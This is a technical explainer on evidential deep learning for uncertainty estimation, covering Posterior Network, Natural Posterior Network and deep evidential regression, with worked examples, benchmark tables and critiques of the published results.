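The budget fixes the integral of the evidence, but the evidence at any one point depends on the scale of the latent space. Suppose a class has N_c = 5,000 training examples whose latent vectors follow a six-dimensional standard Gaussian. The density at the centre is (2π)^(−3) = 0.00403, so the centre has about 20 pseudo-counts. If the encoder halves all its outputs and the flow adjusts, the standard deviation becomes 0.5, the density at the centre becomes 2⁶ = 64 times as high, and the pseudo-count rises to about 1,290.

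The training data have not changed. About 72 of the 5,000 examples lay within a distance of 1 from the centre, and those same examples now lie within 0.5. Yet in a ten-class problem where the other classes have no density at this point, the vacuity falls from 0.33 to 0.008, and the mean probability of the class rises from 0.70 to 0.99.

A pseudo-count is therefore a number of training examples per unit of latent volume, and the unit is arbitrary, just as population density can be given per square mile or per square kilometre. In a six-dimensional latent space, the pseudo-count changes with the sixth power of the unit of length, so a large pseudo-count does not mean that many training examples resemble the input.

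The pseudo-counts also depend on the number of latent dimensions. At the centre of a standard Gaussian, 5,000 examples give 796 pseudo-counts in two dimensions, 20 in six and 0.5 in ten. Charpentier and colleagues tried 2, 6, 10 and 32 dimensions and found that 32 was too many. In Natural Posterior Network, they increased the certainty budget with the latent dimension because this helped the density cover the larger volume. The budget then no longer equals the number of training examples.

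The network can reduce its loss by changing the scale, contracting each class without classifying any input differently. In the six-dimensional example, the squared distance of a training point from the centre averages 6. At that distance the density is 5% of its peak, which gives one pseudo-count and, with ten classes, a mean probability of 2/11 = 0.18 for the correct class. Halving the standard deviation raises the pseudo-count to 64 and the probability to 0.88.

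Charpentier and colleagues place a batch normalization layer between the encoder and the flows. It standardizes each latent coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch of training examples, so shrinking all the outputs together has no effect. They say they added the layer for stability, because it helps the encoder's outputs land where the flows have some density.

Batch normalization constrains the overall variance of each latent coordinate, but not the spread of each class. Suppose that on some coordinate half of the classes centre on −0.995 and half on 0.995, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The overall variance is 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, as required. If all six coordinates look like this, a Gaussian class with 5,000 training examples has about 20 million pseudo-counts at its centre, although its pseudo-counts still integrate to 5,000 over the latent space. Batch normalization usually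 also learns a new scale and shift after standardizing, which loosens the constraint on the overall variance.

### The loss

For an input with label y, Posterior Network minimizes

L = E[−ln p_y] − λ · H(Dir(α)),

where the expectation runs over probability vectors p drawn from Dir(α), H is the differential entropy and λ is the entropy weight. The first term is the uncertain cross-entropy, which Biloš, Charpentier and Günnemann (2019), in *Uncertainty on Asynchronous Time Event Prediction*, introduced for models that predict the next event in an irregular sequence, such as the appliance that a household will use next.

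Ordinary cross-entropy is −ln m_y, the negative log of the mean probability. The uncertain version averages the log over the whole distribution. By Jensen's inequality it is never smaller than ordinary cross-entropy, and the gap grows with the spread of the Dirichlet. Both terms have closed forms:

E[−ln p_y] = ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y),

H(Dir(α)) = ln B(α) + (α₀ − K) · ψ(α₀) − Σ_c (α_c − 1) · ψ(α_c),

where ψ is again the derivative of ln Γ and B(α) = Γ(α₁) ⋯ Γ(α_K) / Γ(α₀). Both papers print the first formula with its sign reversed, which would make the loss negative. The table gives the terms for the three distributions used earlier, with class one as the label.

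| Quantity | Dir(1,1,1) | Dir(30,30,30) | Dir(88,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of the mean | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.022 |
| Uncertain cross-entropy | 1.500 | 1.110 | 0.023 |
| Entropy | −0.69 | −3.33 | −7.00 |
| Loss with λ = 1 | 2.19 | 4.44 | 7.02 |
| Loss with λ = 10⁻⁵ | 1.500 | 1.110 | 0.023 |

Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, uncertain cross-entropy separates the first two distributions and gives the concentrated one a lower loss. On its own, it would always decrease as evidence for the correct class grew. The entropy term counteracts this. With λ = 1, it is so strong that the flat distribution has a lower loss than Dir(88,1,1), a confident and correct prediction.

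With λ = 1 the loss is a standard objective from variational inference, the approximation of a Bayesian posterior by a simpler distribution. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, and maximizing it means minimizing

E[−ln p_y] + KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1,…,1)].

The density of the uniform prior Dir(1,…,1) is the constant Γ(K), so the KL term equals −H(Dir(α)) − ln Γ(K), and the two objectives differ only by a constant. The reviewer who raised the problem of shared latent points also noticed that the loss matches the reverse-KL loss of Prior Networks with β = 1. There, the target for a label y has the parameter 2 for class y and 1 for every other class. The target's log-density is ln p_y plus a constant, so the loss is again E[−ln p_y] − H(Dir(α)) up to a constant. The loss was therefore less original than Charpentier and colleagues had suggested, and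 the conference's meta-review recommended toning down the claim.

Charpentier and colleagues set λ = 10⁻⁵ in their experiments, having found the results fairly insensitive to this weight. Dividing the loss by λ gives the ELBO for a model that treats every label as 100,000 identical observations instead of one, so λ, rather than the number of training examples, determines how much evidence the loss favours. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) later varied the weight in Natural Posterior Network and also found little effect on the performance scores. However, a very strong entropy term lowered performance, more so on datasets with little label noise.

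The early evidence for uncertain cross-entropy is mixed in quality. Biloš and colleagues trained two small networks on 1,500 points from three Gaussian clusters. The network with ordinary cross-entropy produced very large Dirichlet parameters that did not match the data, while the one with uncertain cross-entropy produced high evidence only near the clusters. But the second network was also penalized for the difference between α₀ and the number of training points within a small radius, which directly trains it to count neighbours. A second experiment was a better test because it used the same regularizer with both losses. The networks were trained on sequences in which 10% of the events had altered times, and uncertain cross-entropy was consistently better at detecting those events.

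### Detecting classes that were left out

Charpentier and colleagues tested Posterior Network on two tabular and two image datasets. They used 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, with five random splits and five random initializations. They compared it with dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, and Prior Networks trained with uniform noise as the OOD sample. They measured OOD detection by AUC-PR, with ID inputs as positives. Dropout and the ensemble have no α₀, so their epistemic score is the inverse variance of the predicted probability.

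For Sensorless Drive, the two held-out classes served as the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The table gives the epistemic AUC-PR on this test and on the image tests. The CIFAR-10 results come from a small convolutional encoder. KMNIST contains Japanese characters, and FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing. The unscaled images have pixel values from 0 to 255, whereas the models were trained on values from 0 to 1.

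| Method | Sensorless Drive, held-out classes | MNIST vs KMNIST | MNIST vs FashionMNIST | MNIST vs unscaled KMNIST | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs unscaled SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 40.6 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 32.0 | 41.7 | 47.1 |
| Ensemble | 50.6 | 96.5 | 96.8 | 42.3 | 55.2 | 90.0 |
| Prior Network, forward KL, noise | 33.2 | 93.4 | 98.2 | 9.8 | 58.0 | 20.3 |
| Prior Network, reverse KL, noise | 38.1 | 53.8 | 72.2 | 8.9 | 56.6 | 17.8 |
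| Prior Network, reverse KL, FashionMNIST | – | 78.1 | 100.0 | 9.1 | – | – |
| Posterior Network | 88.7 | 94.6 | 97.2 | 100.0 | 72.8 | 100.0 |
| Random ranking (estimate) | 47 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 32 | 32 |

The last row is based on the assumption that Charpentier and colleagues pooled the ID test inputs with every held-out example on Sensorless Drive, with all 70,000 images of KMNIST or FashionMNIST, and with the 26,032 images of the SVHN test set. The SVHN scores support this assumption, because the reverse-KL Prior Network scores 17.76 on the unscaled images, which is exactly the lowest AUC-PR that any ranking of the SVHN pool can reach.

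On Sensorless Drive, Posterior Network scored 88.7 and the ensemble scored 50.6, barely better than random ranking, even though the ensemble classified more accurately (99.4% against 98.0%). On Segment, a smaller dataset of measurements from image regions, with the class "sky" held out, Posterior Network scored 98.1 and the ensemble 58.1.

The result depends on the type and size of the flow. With radial flows of size 2 instead of 6, the OOD score on Sensorless Drive rose from 88.7 to 98.0, but accuracy fell from 98.0% to 96.1%. With an inverse autoregressive flow, a more flexible type, accuracy was 99.5% and the OOD score 88.7. Mixtures of Gaussians, which also integrate to one, scored only between 61 and 72, so a normalized density gives good detection only if it also fits the latent features closely.

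### Handwritten digits and photographs

On the handwritten digits, the results were closer. A reverse-KL Prior Network trained with FashionMNIST as its OOD sample detected FashionMNIST perfectly but scored 78.1 on KMNIST, where Posterior Network scored 94.6. This supports the objection that a finite OOD sample covers only part of what lies outside the training distribution. However, a Prior Network also beat Posterior Network on OOD data it had not trained with. The forward-KL version, trained with noise, scored 98.2 on FashionMNIST against 97.2 for Posterior Network. The ensemble also beat Posterior Network on KMNIST, scoring 96.5.

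On CIFAR-10, whether the ensemble beats Posterior Network depends on which score is used for the ensemble. With the epistemic score, Posterior Network reaches 72.8 and the ensemble 55.2. Charpentier and colleagues also report an aleatoric score, the largest mean probability, with which the ensemble reaches 77.8 and Posterior Network 72.8. A user with both scores would pick the better one, which puts the ensemble ahead on this test.

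Another reviewer explained why the inverse variance may be unfair to ensembles. For a Dirichlet, the variance of a class probability with mean m is m(1 − m)/(α₀ + 1), so m(1 − m)/variance gives α₀ + 1, but the inverse variance also depends on m. If the true α₀ is 99, the inverse variance is 400 for a mean of 0.5 and 1,111 for a mean of 0.9, although the evidence is the same. On MNIST the choice of measure made little difference. In a separate comparison of uncertainty measures, the ensemble scored 97.4 on KMNIST with mutual information and 97.2 with inverse variance, while Posterior Network scored 96.0.

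Charpentier and colleagues also trained a larger encoder, VGG16. Posterior Network reached 84.9% accuracy, compared with 27.5% for the Prior Network trained with forward KL and 64.8% for the one trained with reverse KL. Malinin and Gales had reached far higher accuracy with both kinds of Prior Network, so the noise-trained versions are weak baselines. One reviewer suspected a problem with the training procedure, since VGG16 can exceed 92% on CIFAR-10. Training on only 60% of the data explains some of the gap.

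On the usual, larger training set, with VGG16 encoders and CIFAR-100 as the OOD sample, the reverse-KL Prior Network reached 88.2% accuracy and an epistemic score of 73.4 on SVHN. Posterior Network reached 90.1% and 75.6, and the ensemble 91.3% and 75.1. Posterior Network's lead over the strongest alternatives thus shrank to about two points or less. With the largest mean probability as the score, the ensemble led by 80.1 to 76.0. Posterior Network's remaining advantage is practical, since it needs one network instead of the ensemble's ten and no OOD sample.

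The type of encoder also mattered. In a comparison of four encoders, the epistemic score on SVHN was 57.7 for a simple convolutional network, 67.1 for AlexNet, 72.3 for ResNet and 77.7 for VGG16, although ResNet was the most accurate classifier. The simple network was slightly more accurate than the convolutional version in the table above (78.6% against 76.5%), but its OOD score was 15 points lower. An encoder can therefore classify well without mapping unfamiliar inputs to empty regions of the latent space.

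### Unscaled inputs and corrupted images

Posterior Network scored 100 on the unscaled images in the table, while several baselines ranked them almost exactly backwards. On unscaled SVHN, the reverse-KL Prior Network assigned practically every house number more evidence than every photograph. This agrees with the argument that a ReLU network's evidence keeps growing along straight lines away from the data, since multiplying an image by 255 moves it far along such a line. In Posterior Network, the same multiplication moves the latent vector away from the training examples, where the flows have almost no density.

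The result does not hold for every architecture. With VGG16 and the usual training set, Posterior Network scored 92.1 on the unscaled images and the ensemble scored 24.4. A simple check of the pixel range would catch all such inputs, so the test is mainly useful for revealing a flaw in the baselines. It is weak evidence of how well a method handles inputs that look plausible but belong to no known class.

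Charpentier and colleagues also applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to CIFAR-10 images. As the corruption grew, Posterior Network's average α₀ fell more than the baselines' did, while its accuracy stayed high. In another test, they blended pairs of digit images in 20 steps. The Dirichlet parameters were large near the clean digits and fell for the blends, and the class probabilities changed smoothly from one digit to the next.

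These tests are small by later standards. The reviewers asked for more OOD datasets, since CIFAR-10 and SVHN are easy to tell apart, and for training sets with more classes. They also asked whether a thousand-class problem such as ImageNet would need a thousand flows. A thousand flows of 80 parameters each would add only 80,000 parameters, but the model would have to evaluate all of them for every input. Natural Posterior Network replaced the per-class flows with a single density.

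### Removing one component at a time

Charpentier and colleagues tested variants of the model in an ablation study. One has no flows, which leaves a direct evidential network with the same loss. Another replaces the full loss with ordinary cross-entropy. Two others use sequential training, which first trains the encoder as a classifier, then freezes it and fits only the flows.

| Variant | Sensorless Drive, accuracy | Sensorless Drive, epistemic OOD | Segment, accuracy | Segment, epistemic OOD |
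|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 98.0 | 88.7 | 96.5 | 98.1 |
| Without flows | 55.4 | 31.2 | 93.1 | 35.5 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 96.6 | 82.6 | 93.9 | 95.9 |
| Sequential, with batch normalization | 98.4 | 71.8 | 93.9 | 99.9 |
| Sequential, without batch normalization | 15.1 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 58.4 |

Removing the flows had by far the largest effect on OOD detection. The Sensorless Drive score fell to 31.2, below the estimate for random ranking. The loss was the same as in the complete model, so most of the improvement over direct evidential networks comes from the normalized density, not the loss.

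The choice of loss mattered less because in Posterior Network even ordinary cross-entropy constrains α₀. The prior adds a fixed 1 to each parameter, so the mean depends on the amount of evidence. If the other nine classes have no pseudo-counts, raising the correct class from 20 to 1,290 lowers ordinary cross-entropy from 0.354 to 0.007 and uncertain cross-entropy from 0.362 to 0.007. Either loss therefore pushes the density up around the training examples, while the certainty budget pushes it down elsewhere.

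Models trained sequentially without batch normalization classified barely better than chance, which is 11% for the nine remaining Sensorless Drive classes and 17% for the six Segment classes. The frozen encoder can place its outputs anywhere, including where the untrained flows have almost no density. At a distance of 10 from the centre of the six-dimensional standard Gaussian, a class with 5,000 examples has about 4 × 10⁻²¹ pseudo-counts. The gradient of the loss with respect to the log-density is proportional to the pseudo-count, so it is too small to move the flow towards the data. The same problem stops direct evidential networks from learning from examples with zero evidence. Batch normalization prevents it by moving the encoder's outputs to where the untrained flows have density.

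Sequential training works when batch normalization is used, and it is convenient because it adds uncertainty estimates to an existing classifier. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that joint training is generally better. Joint training raised the OOD score on Sensorless Drive from 71.8 to 88.7, but on Segment sequential training had a slightly higher OOD score, 99.9, and lower accuracy.

In 2023, Charpentier and colleagues tested joint training of the encoder and flow on a harder problem, using Natural Posterior Network with CIFAR-100 and five OOD datasets. Joint training was better on most measures, and separate learning rates for the encoder and the flow further improved the OOD results. Batch normalization and retraining the encoder's last layer also helped the flow-based model considerably. They attribute these gains to the difficulty of fitting a density in a high-dimensional latent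 space.

The quality of the encoder mattered at least as much. With a ResNet50 encoder, the average epistemic OOD score was 76.9 after pretraining on CIFAR-100 itself, 85.8 without pretraining and 89.1 after pretraining on ImageNet. An encoder that has learned only to separate the training classes may discard features that would reveal an unfamiliar input, a failure known as feature collapse.

Charpentier and colleagues tried two remedies for feature collapse. One adds a loss term that trains the model to reconstruct the input from the latent vector, but some features still collapsed. The other is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which limits how much the encoder can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs. It reduced the collapse and improved OOD detection on simple datasets such as MNIST, but it lowered accuracy on shifted data and brought no significant gain on CIFAR-100. In one test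 with coloured digits, an encoder forced to keep the colour classified worse when the colours changed, because colour is irrelevant to the label. Features that help to recognize an unfamiliar input can therefore be ones that a classifier should ignore.

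## Natural Posterior Network: one density for classes, real values and counts

Posterior Network handles only classification and needs a separate normalizing flow for every class. Natural Posterior Network (NatPN), which Charpentier and colleagues published at ICLR 2022, removes both restrictions. It still adds pseudo-counts to a prior, but it works for any target whose distribution belongs to the exponential family, and it uses a single flow to determine the amount of evidence.

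### Exponential families and their conjugate priors

An exponential family is a set of distributions whose density has the form

P(y|θ) = h(y) · exp(θᵀu(y) − A(θ)).

The vector θ contains the natural parameters, h(y) does not depend on θ, and A(θ) makes the total probability equal one. The sufficient statistic u(y) contains all the information an observation gives about θ. For a class label, it is a vector with a 1 for the observed class and 0 elsewhere. For a real value with a Normal distribution, it is the pair (y, y²), and for a count with a Poisson distribution, it is y.

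Every exponential family has a conjugate prior,

Q(θ|χ, n) = η(χ, n) · exp(n · θᵀχ − n · A(θ)),

where η(χ, n) is a normalizing factor. The parameter n is the evidence, a number of imagined observations, and χ is their average sufficient statistic. After N real observations, the posterior has the parameters

χ_post = (n_prior · χ_prior + Σ u(y_j)) / (n_prior + N), n_post = n_prior + N.

For classes, this is the counting rule in different notation, with α = n · χ. The spinner's flat prior Dir(1,1,1) has χ = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and n = 3. Ten spins with counts 7, 2 and 1 give χ_post = (8/13, 3/13, 2/13) and n_post = 13, which is Dir(8,3,2), the same posterior as before.

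### A decoder for the prediction and a flow for the evidence

NatPN replaces the real observations with values of χ and n that it predicts for each input:

χ_post = (n_prior · χ_prior + n · χ) / (n_prior + n), n_post = n_prior + n.

As in Posterior Network, an encoder maps the input to a latent vector z. A linear decoder turns z into χ, which for classification is the usual softmax output. The flow gives n = N_H · P(z), where P(z) is a single density for all training inputs and N_H is the certainty budget. Charpentier and colleagues train the three parts jointly with Posterior Network's loss, and for most datasets they also fit the flow alone before and after the joint training.

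With ten classes, they use a uniform prior with n_prior = 10. If the decoder gives one class a probability of 0.9 and the flow supplies n = 90, the posterior mean for that class is

(10 · 0.1 + 90 · 0.9) / 100 = 0.82.

Posterior Network gives the same value for 90 pseudo-counts, but it computes the 0.9 from the class densities, whereas NatPN's decoder outputs it whether or not training data is nearby. For an unfamiliar input, the decoder may still give one class a probability of 0.99, but with n = 0.1 the posterior mean for that class is only 0.11.

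A single flow also takes less time. On 4,096 CIFAR-10 images, NatPN took 76 milliseconds, Posterior Network with its ten flows took 89, and single-pass networks without a flow took 62. Posterior Network's running time grows with the number of classes.

Charpentier and colleagues also tried budgets that grow exponentially with the dimension H. In H dimensions, the density of a standard Gaussian at its own samples averages (4π)^(−H/2), which is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for H = 16. If the budget were the number of training images, 40,000, an average input would receive 0.00006 units of evidence, and the prior would dominate the prediction. One of their budgets, (4π)^(H/2), raises the average evidence to 1.

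Natural Posterior Network uses a budget of e¹⁶ (about 8.9 million) for 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images and e⁸ (about 3,000) for 48,000 MNIST images. The paper describes these scaled budgets as more stable than the number of training examples and no worse in low dimensions, but its own results contradict the second claim. With four latent dimensions, a budget equal to the number of training examples gave 86% to 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a budget of e^(H/2) gave 61% to 69%.

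### Three kinds of target

The table shows how the general rule applies to the three kinds of target in the experiments. The Normal-inverse-gamma distribution is a joint distribution over the mean and variance of a Normal. The last column gives the distribution of a new observation after averaging over the uncertain parameters.

| Target | Distribution | Conjugate prior | χ and n | Prior in the experiments | Predictive distribution |
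|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Categorical | Dirichlet(α) | χ = α/n, n = Σ α_c | χ = 1/K for each class, n = K | Categorical |
| Real value | Normal | Normal-inverse-gamma(μ₀, λ, α, β) | χ = (μ₀, μ₀² + 2β/n), n = λ = 2α | χ = (0, 100), n = 1 | Student's t |
| Count | Poisson | Gamma(α, β) | χ = α/n, n = β | χ = 1, n = 1 | Negative binomial |

For a real value, χ contains the mean and the mean square of the imagined observations, so their variance is the second entry minus the square of the first. The prior therefore corresponds to a Normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. This is very wide because Charpentier and colleagues rescale the training targets to a standard deviation of 1.

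A prior this wide also affects the noise estimate. If the decoder predicts a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, then χ = (1.5, 2.5). With n = 99, the posterior is χ_post = (1.485, 3.475), and the variance is 1.27, about five times the decoder's value. With n = 9,999, the variance is 0.26. At moderate evidence, much of the estimated noise in the data therefore comes from the prior.

For counts, the default prediction is hardly cautious. A Gamma prior with χ = 1 and n = 1 gives an expected count of 1 and a probability of only 0.001 for a count of ten or more. A model of hourly bike rentals would therefore confidently forecast almost no rentals for an input without any evidence, and the problem would be visible only in the low value of n. In their later study of design choices, Charpentier and colleagues concluded that the prior has no strong effect on final performance. But benchmark scores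 mostly reflect inputs near the training data and the ranking of uncertainties, so they would show little of this problem.

### Far from the training data

The certainty budget limits evidence in the latent space, but an encoder can still map a remote input to a dense region. Charpentier and colleagues rule this out in the limit. They prove (Theorem 1) that for almost every input x, the evidence for the scaled input δ · x tends to zero as δ grows to infinity, so the prediction returns to the prior.

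The theorem has three conditions. The encoder must consist of ReLU or similar units, so that it is linear, f(x) = Vx + a, in each of finitely many regions of the input space. The rows of V must be linearly independent in every region. The latent density must have bounded derivatives.

The proof follows a ray from the origin through x. Beyond some distance the ray stays in a single region, where the latent vector is δ · Vx + a. Since Vx is nonzero for almost every x, the latent vector goes to infinity, and the density must then tend to zero. If the density kept returning to some level ε ever farther out, the bound on its derivatives would keep it above ε/2 in a ball of fixed size around each such point. Infinitely many separate balls would contain infinite probability, but a density integrates to one. The published proof instead relies on the claim that the density has a finite integral along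 the ray, which normalization over the whole space does not guarantee in more than one dimension, but the conclusion still holds. Charpentier and colleagues also prove it directly for radial flows and Gaussian mixtures.

The theorem does not give the rate at which the evidence falls with distance. It also does not limit the evidence at any finite distance, so the evidence can rise along the ray before it falls. On CIFAR-10, multiplying the pixel values by 255 did not move the inputs far enough for perfect detection, and the epistemic AUC-PR was 94.9. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem guarantees nothing for valid photographs.

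It also allows the encoder to ignore many changes to an input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and the latent space has 16 coordinates, so within each linear region the image can change in at least 3,056 independent directions without affecting the latent vector or the evidence. Charpentier and colleagues argue that independent rows rule out such directions, but that would require at least as many latent coordinates as input values. The theorem still holds because almost no ray from the origin points exactly along an ignored direction.

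### Adding evidence across an ensemble

Charpentier and colleagues combine several NatPN models by repeating the Bayesian update, once per model:

χ_post = (n_prior · χ_prior + Σ n_k · χ_k) / (n_prior + Σ n_k), n_post = n_prior + Σ n_k.

This ensemble weights each member's prediction by its evidence, whereas an ordinary ensemble weights all members equally. If one of five models has 90 units of evidence and gives a class a probability of 0.9, while the other four have no evidence, the combined prediction is 0.82, the same as for the informed model alone. Averaging the five posterior means would give 0.24, because four of them are at the uniform 0.1. If no model has any evidence, the result is the prior.

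The rule treats each model's evidence as separate observations, although all the models learned from the same training set. Five models that each have 90 units of evidence and assign 0.9 to the same class produce a total of 460, including the prior, and a probability of 0.88. The total also grows when models disagree. If two models with 90 units each assign 0.9 to different classes, the combined prediction is 0.44 for each class and n_post is 190, compared with 100 for either model alone. An epistemic score based on n_post would therefore indicate more certainty despite the disagreement, whereas in an ordinary ensemble the same disagreement would raise the epistemic score.

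### Classification results

The table shows accuracy and OOD detection, measured by AUC-PR, for models trained on CIFAR-10. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity face photographs. The aleatoric score is the negative entropy of the predicted class distribution. The epistemic score is the evidence, except for the ordinary ensemble and dropout, where it is the variance of the winning class's probability. Charpentier and colleagues averaged most results over five training runs. The ordinary ensemble had five members, and the dropout baseline used five passes per input. They do not give the size of the NatPN ensemble, but it took 4.9 times as long as a single NatPN, which suggests five members.

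| Method | Accuracy | SVHN, aleatoric | SVHN, epistemic | CelebA, aleatoric | CelebA, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 88.2 | 80.6 | 73.1 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| Ensemble | 90.0 | 85.3 | 82.5 | 76.2 | 74.2 |
| Prior Network, trained with SVHN | 88.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 67.7 | 59.6 |
| Posterior Network | 88.0 | 82.4 | 79.2 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| NatPN | 87.9 | 82.3 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| NatPN ensemble | 89.2 | 85.7 | 83.2 | 79.0 | 82.1 |

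NatPN and Posterior Network score too closely to rank one above the other, since the epistemic SVHN scores vary by more than a point between runs. NatPN scores almost five points below the ensemble on SVHN and almost three points above it on CelebA. The Prior Network's SVHN score is near-perfect because its training data included SVHN images, and it is the weakest method in the table on CelebA.

On SVHN, NatPN's aleatoric score (82.3) detects unfamiliar images better than its epistemic score (77.8), which uses the evidence and is meant for that purpose. Charpentier and colleagues list 60 combinations of latent dimension, budget and flow for CIFAR-10, and the aleatoric score was higher on SVHN in all of them. Among the combinations with about 88% accuracy, the aleatoric score ranged from 75 to 84 and the epistemic score from 41 to 78. The main results use the combination with the highest epistemic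 score on both SVHN and CelebA. A developer without OOD data could not have singled out that combination, because 25 combinations were about equally accurate.

The aleatoric score probably does better because, like any score based on the mean, it responds to both missing evidence and uncertain predictions from the decoder, while n responds only to missing evidence.

The evidence was more useful for a NatPN trained on FashionMNIST. The model's epistemic score separated clothing from handwritten digits with an AUC-PR of 96.5, compared with 81.1 for its aleatoric score and 90.8 for the ensemble's epistemic score.

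On Sensorless Drive, NatPN's single shared density detected the two held-out classes less well than Posterior Network's separate flows, with an epistemic score of 79.5 against 92.6 at nearly equal accuracy (99.6%). The ensemble scored 32.6, below the roughly 40 expected from random ranking. Charpentier and colleagues attribute the generally similar results of NatPN and Posterior Network to their similar designs and do not discuss the gap between them here. One possible explanation is that a flow deforms a single connected Gaussian, so it has trouble forming nine separate clusters without leaving some density between them, where a held-out class may land. Posterior Network avoids this difficulty by using one flow per class.

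### Bike rentals and room depth

The Bike Sharing dataset records hourly rentals, which Charpentier and colleagues modelled both as real values and as counts. They trained on summer data only, used the other three seasons as OOD data, and removed the date, month and season features because these would have made OOD detection trivial. They compared NatPN with evidential regression, in which the network directly outputs the Normal-inverse-gamma parameters.

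The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE) in rentals, a calibration error, and the epistemic AUC-ROC for each season, where 50 is chance level. The calibration error compares predicted intervals with the share of observations that fall inside them, and lower is better.

| Model | RMSE | Calibration error | Winter | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, Normal | 48.0 | 5.9 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 67.8 |
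| Evidential regression, Normal | 49.6 | 3.8 | 55.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| NatPN, Normal | 49.9 | 2.0 | 87.7 | 68.7 | 71.7 |
| Ensemble, Poisson | 48.2 | 55.3 | 95.3 | 75.6 | 78.9 |
| NatPN, Poisson | 51.8 | 31.0 | 96.7 | 78.5 | 82.4 |

Evidential regression predicted rentals as accurately as NatPN but barely detected the other seasons as out-of-distribution. With a Normal target, NatPN detected each of those seasons better than the ensemble and was better calibrated, but its error was slightly larger.

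All the models were much worse calibrated with a Poisson target, and Charpentier and colleagues suspect that this distribution does not suit the task. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so an hour with 200 expected rentals should have a standard deviation of about 14, but the typical error was around 50. The Poisson models were still better at recognizing other seasons, so a model can rank unfamiliar inputs well even when its predicted intervals are badly wrong.

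The Poisson version was also sensitive to its settings. With four latent dimensions, the RMSE ranged from about 780 to 133,000 rentals, depending on the budget and flow. With 32 dimensions, many combinations had an RMSE close to 50.

The largest regression test used NYU Depth v2, a dataset of about 50,000 photographs of rooms. The task is to predict the distance to the camera at every pixel. Evidential regression had an RMSE of 28.9 cm, NatPN 29.7 cm and dropout 47.0 cm. As OOD data, Charpentier and colleagues used photographs of classrooms and churches from LSUN and street scenes from the driving dataset KITTI. NatPN's epistemic AUC-PR on these three sets was 89.1, 90.6 and 93.2, compared with 70.2, 64.0 and 62.7 for evidential regression. NatPN's aleatoric scores were again higher than its epistemic scores, at 94.1, 98.7 and 98.9, but dropout had the best aleatoric score for classrooms,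 at 95.3. These figures come from one training run per method, and the comparison does not include an ensemble.

On small tabular datasets, the NatPN ensemble did not always improve on a single NatPN. On a dataset of robot arm movements, both had a rounded RMSE of 0.08, but the ensemble's calibration error was 5.5, compared with 2.0 for the single NatPN.

### Out of distribution relative to a task

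Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that NatPN can detect only inputs that are unusual for its task, because the encoder may discard features that do not help to predict the target. If the task is to classify objects by shape, they expect NatPN to miss a change of colour. They consider this definition of OOD reasonable in practice, but it means that the same photograph can be in-distribution for one model and OOD for another trained on the same images with different labels. It also requires labelled data, whereas a density model of the raw inputs would need none.

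In the depth experiment, predicted uncertainty separated familiar from unfamiliar images less clearly on NYU Depth than on MNIST. Charpentier and colleagues explain that estimating depth still makes sense for a photograph of a church, but classifying a Japanese character as a digit does not.

They name two further limits. Uncertainty near the training data depends on how well training converges and on whether the encoder and target distribution suit the problem, as the bike rentals show. NatPN may also fail on OOD data that resemble the training data. They left CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet out of the CIFAR-10 tests because those datasets also contain vehicles and animals and so may not count as OOD. The published scores therefore come from easier comparisons, such as objects against house numbers or faces.

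Later work has adapted NatPN and used it as a baseline. *PRESCRIBE* (2025) adapts it to predict how single cells respond to perturbations, after finding that the standard version cannot be applied directly. *PRESCRIBE* describes NatPN's confidence as n_post minus the entropy of the prediction. In a ten-class problem, n_post starts at 10 and can reach the thousands, while the entropy never exceeds 2.3, so this difference would be almost entirely evidence. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares NatPN with deep ensembles, dropout and other methods on ten datasets.

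## Evidential regression and the parameter the data cannot fix

Deep evidential regression outputs the evidence directly, without a density model. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Deep Evidential Regression* as the real-valued counterpart to Sensoy and colleagues' classifier. Amini and various co-authors soon applied it to lidar-based navigation and to predicting molecular properties. Natural Posterior Network outperformed it at recognizing unfamiliar seasons and scenes.

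### Four outputs for one prediction

The model treats each target y as a draw from a Normal distribution with an unknown mean μ and an unknown variance σ². For every input, the network outputs four numbers, (γ, ν, α, β), which define a Normal-inverse-gamma distribution over μ and σ²:

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β), μ ~ Normal(γ, σ²/ν).

The predicted value is γ. The parameter ν is the number of imagined observations behind the mean, and 2α is the number behind the variance. (Here α and β have nothing to do with the Dirichlet parameters, and ν is the λ of Natural Posterior Network's Normal-inverse-gamma prior.) SoftPlus activations keep ν, α and β positive, and adding 1 to α keeps the expected variance finite. The two uncertainties are

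aleatoric: E[σ²] = β/(α − 1),

epistemic: Var[μ] = β/(ν(α − 1)).

Haußmann and colleagues use the law of total variance to define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so the two add up to the variance of y. The epistemic part is always 1/ν times the aleatoric part, so ν alone determines the split.

Training data contain y but never μ or σ². Averaging over the unknown mean and variance gives the probability of y itself, a Student-t distribution, which resembles a Normal but has heavier tails:

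p(y | γ, ν, α, β) = St(y; γ, β(1 + ν)/(να), 2α).

Its centre is γ, its squared width is β(1 + ν)/(να), and it has 2α degrees of freedom. The heaviness of the tails decreases as α grows. The loss is the negative log of this probability plus a regularizer:

L = −ln p(y | γ, ν, α, β) + λ · |y − γ| · (2ν + α).

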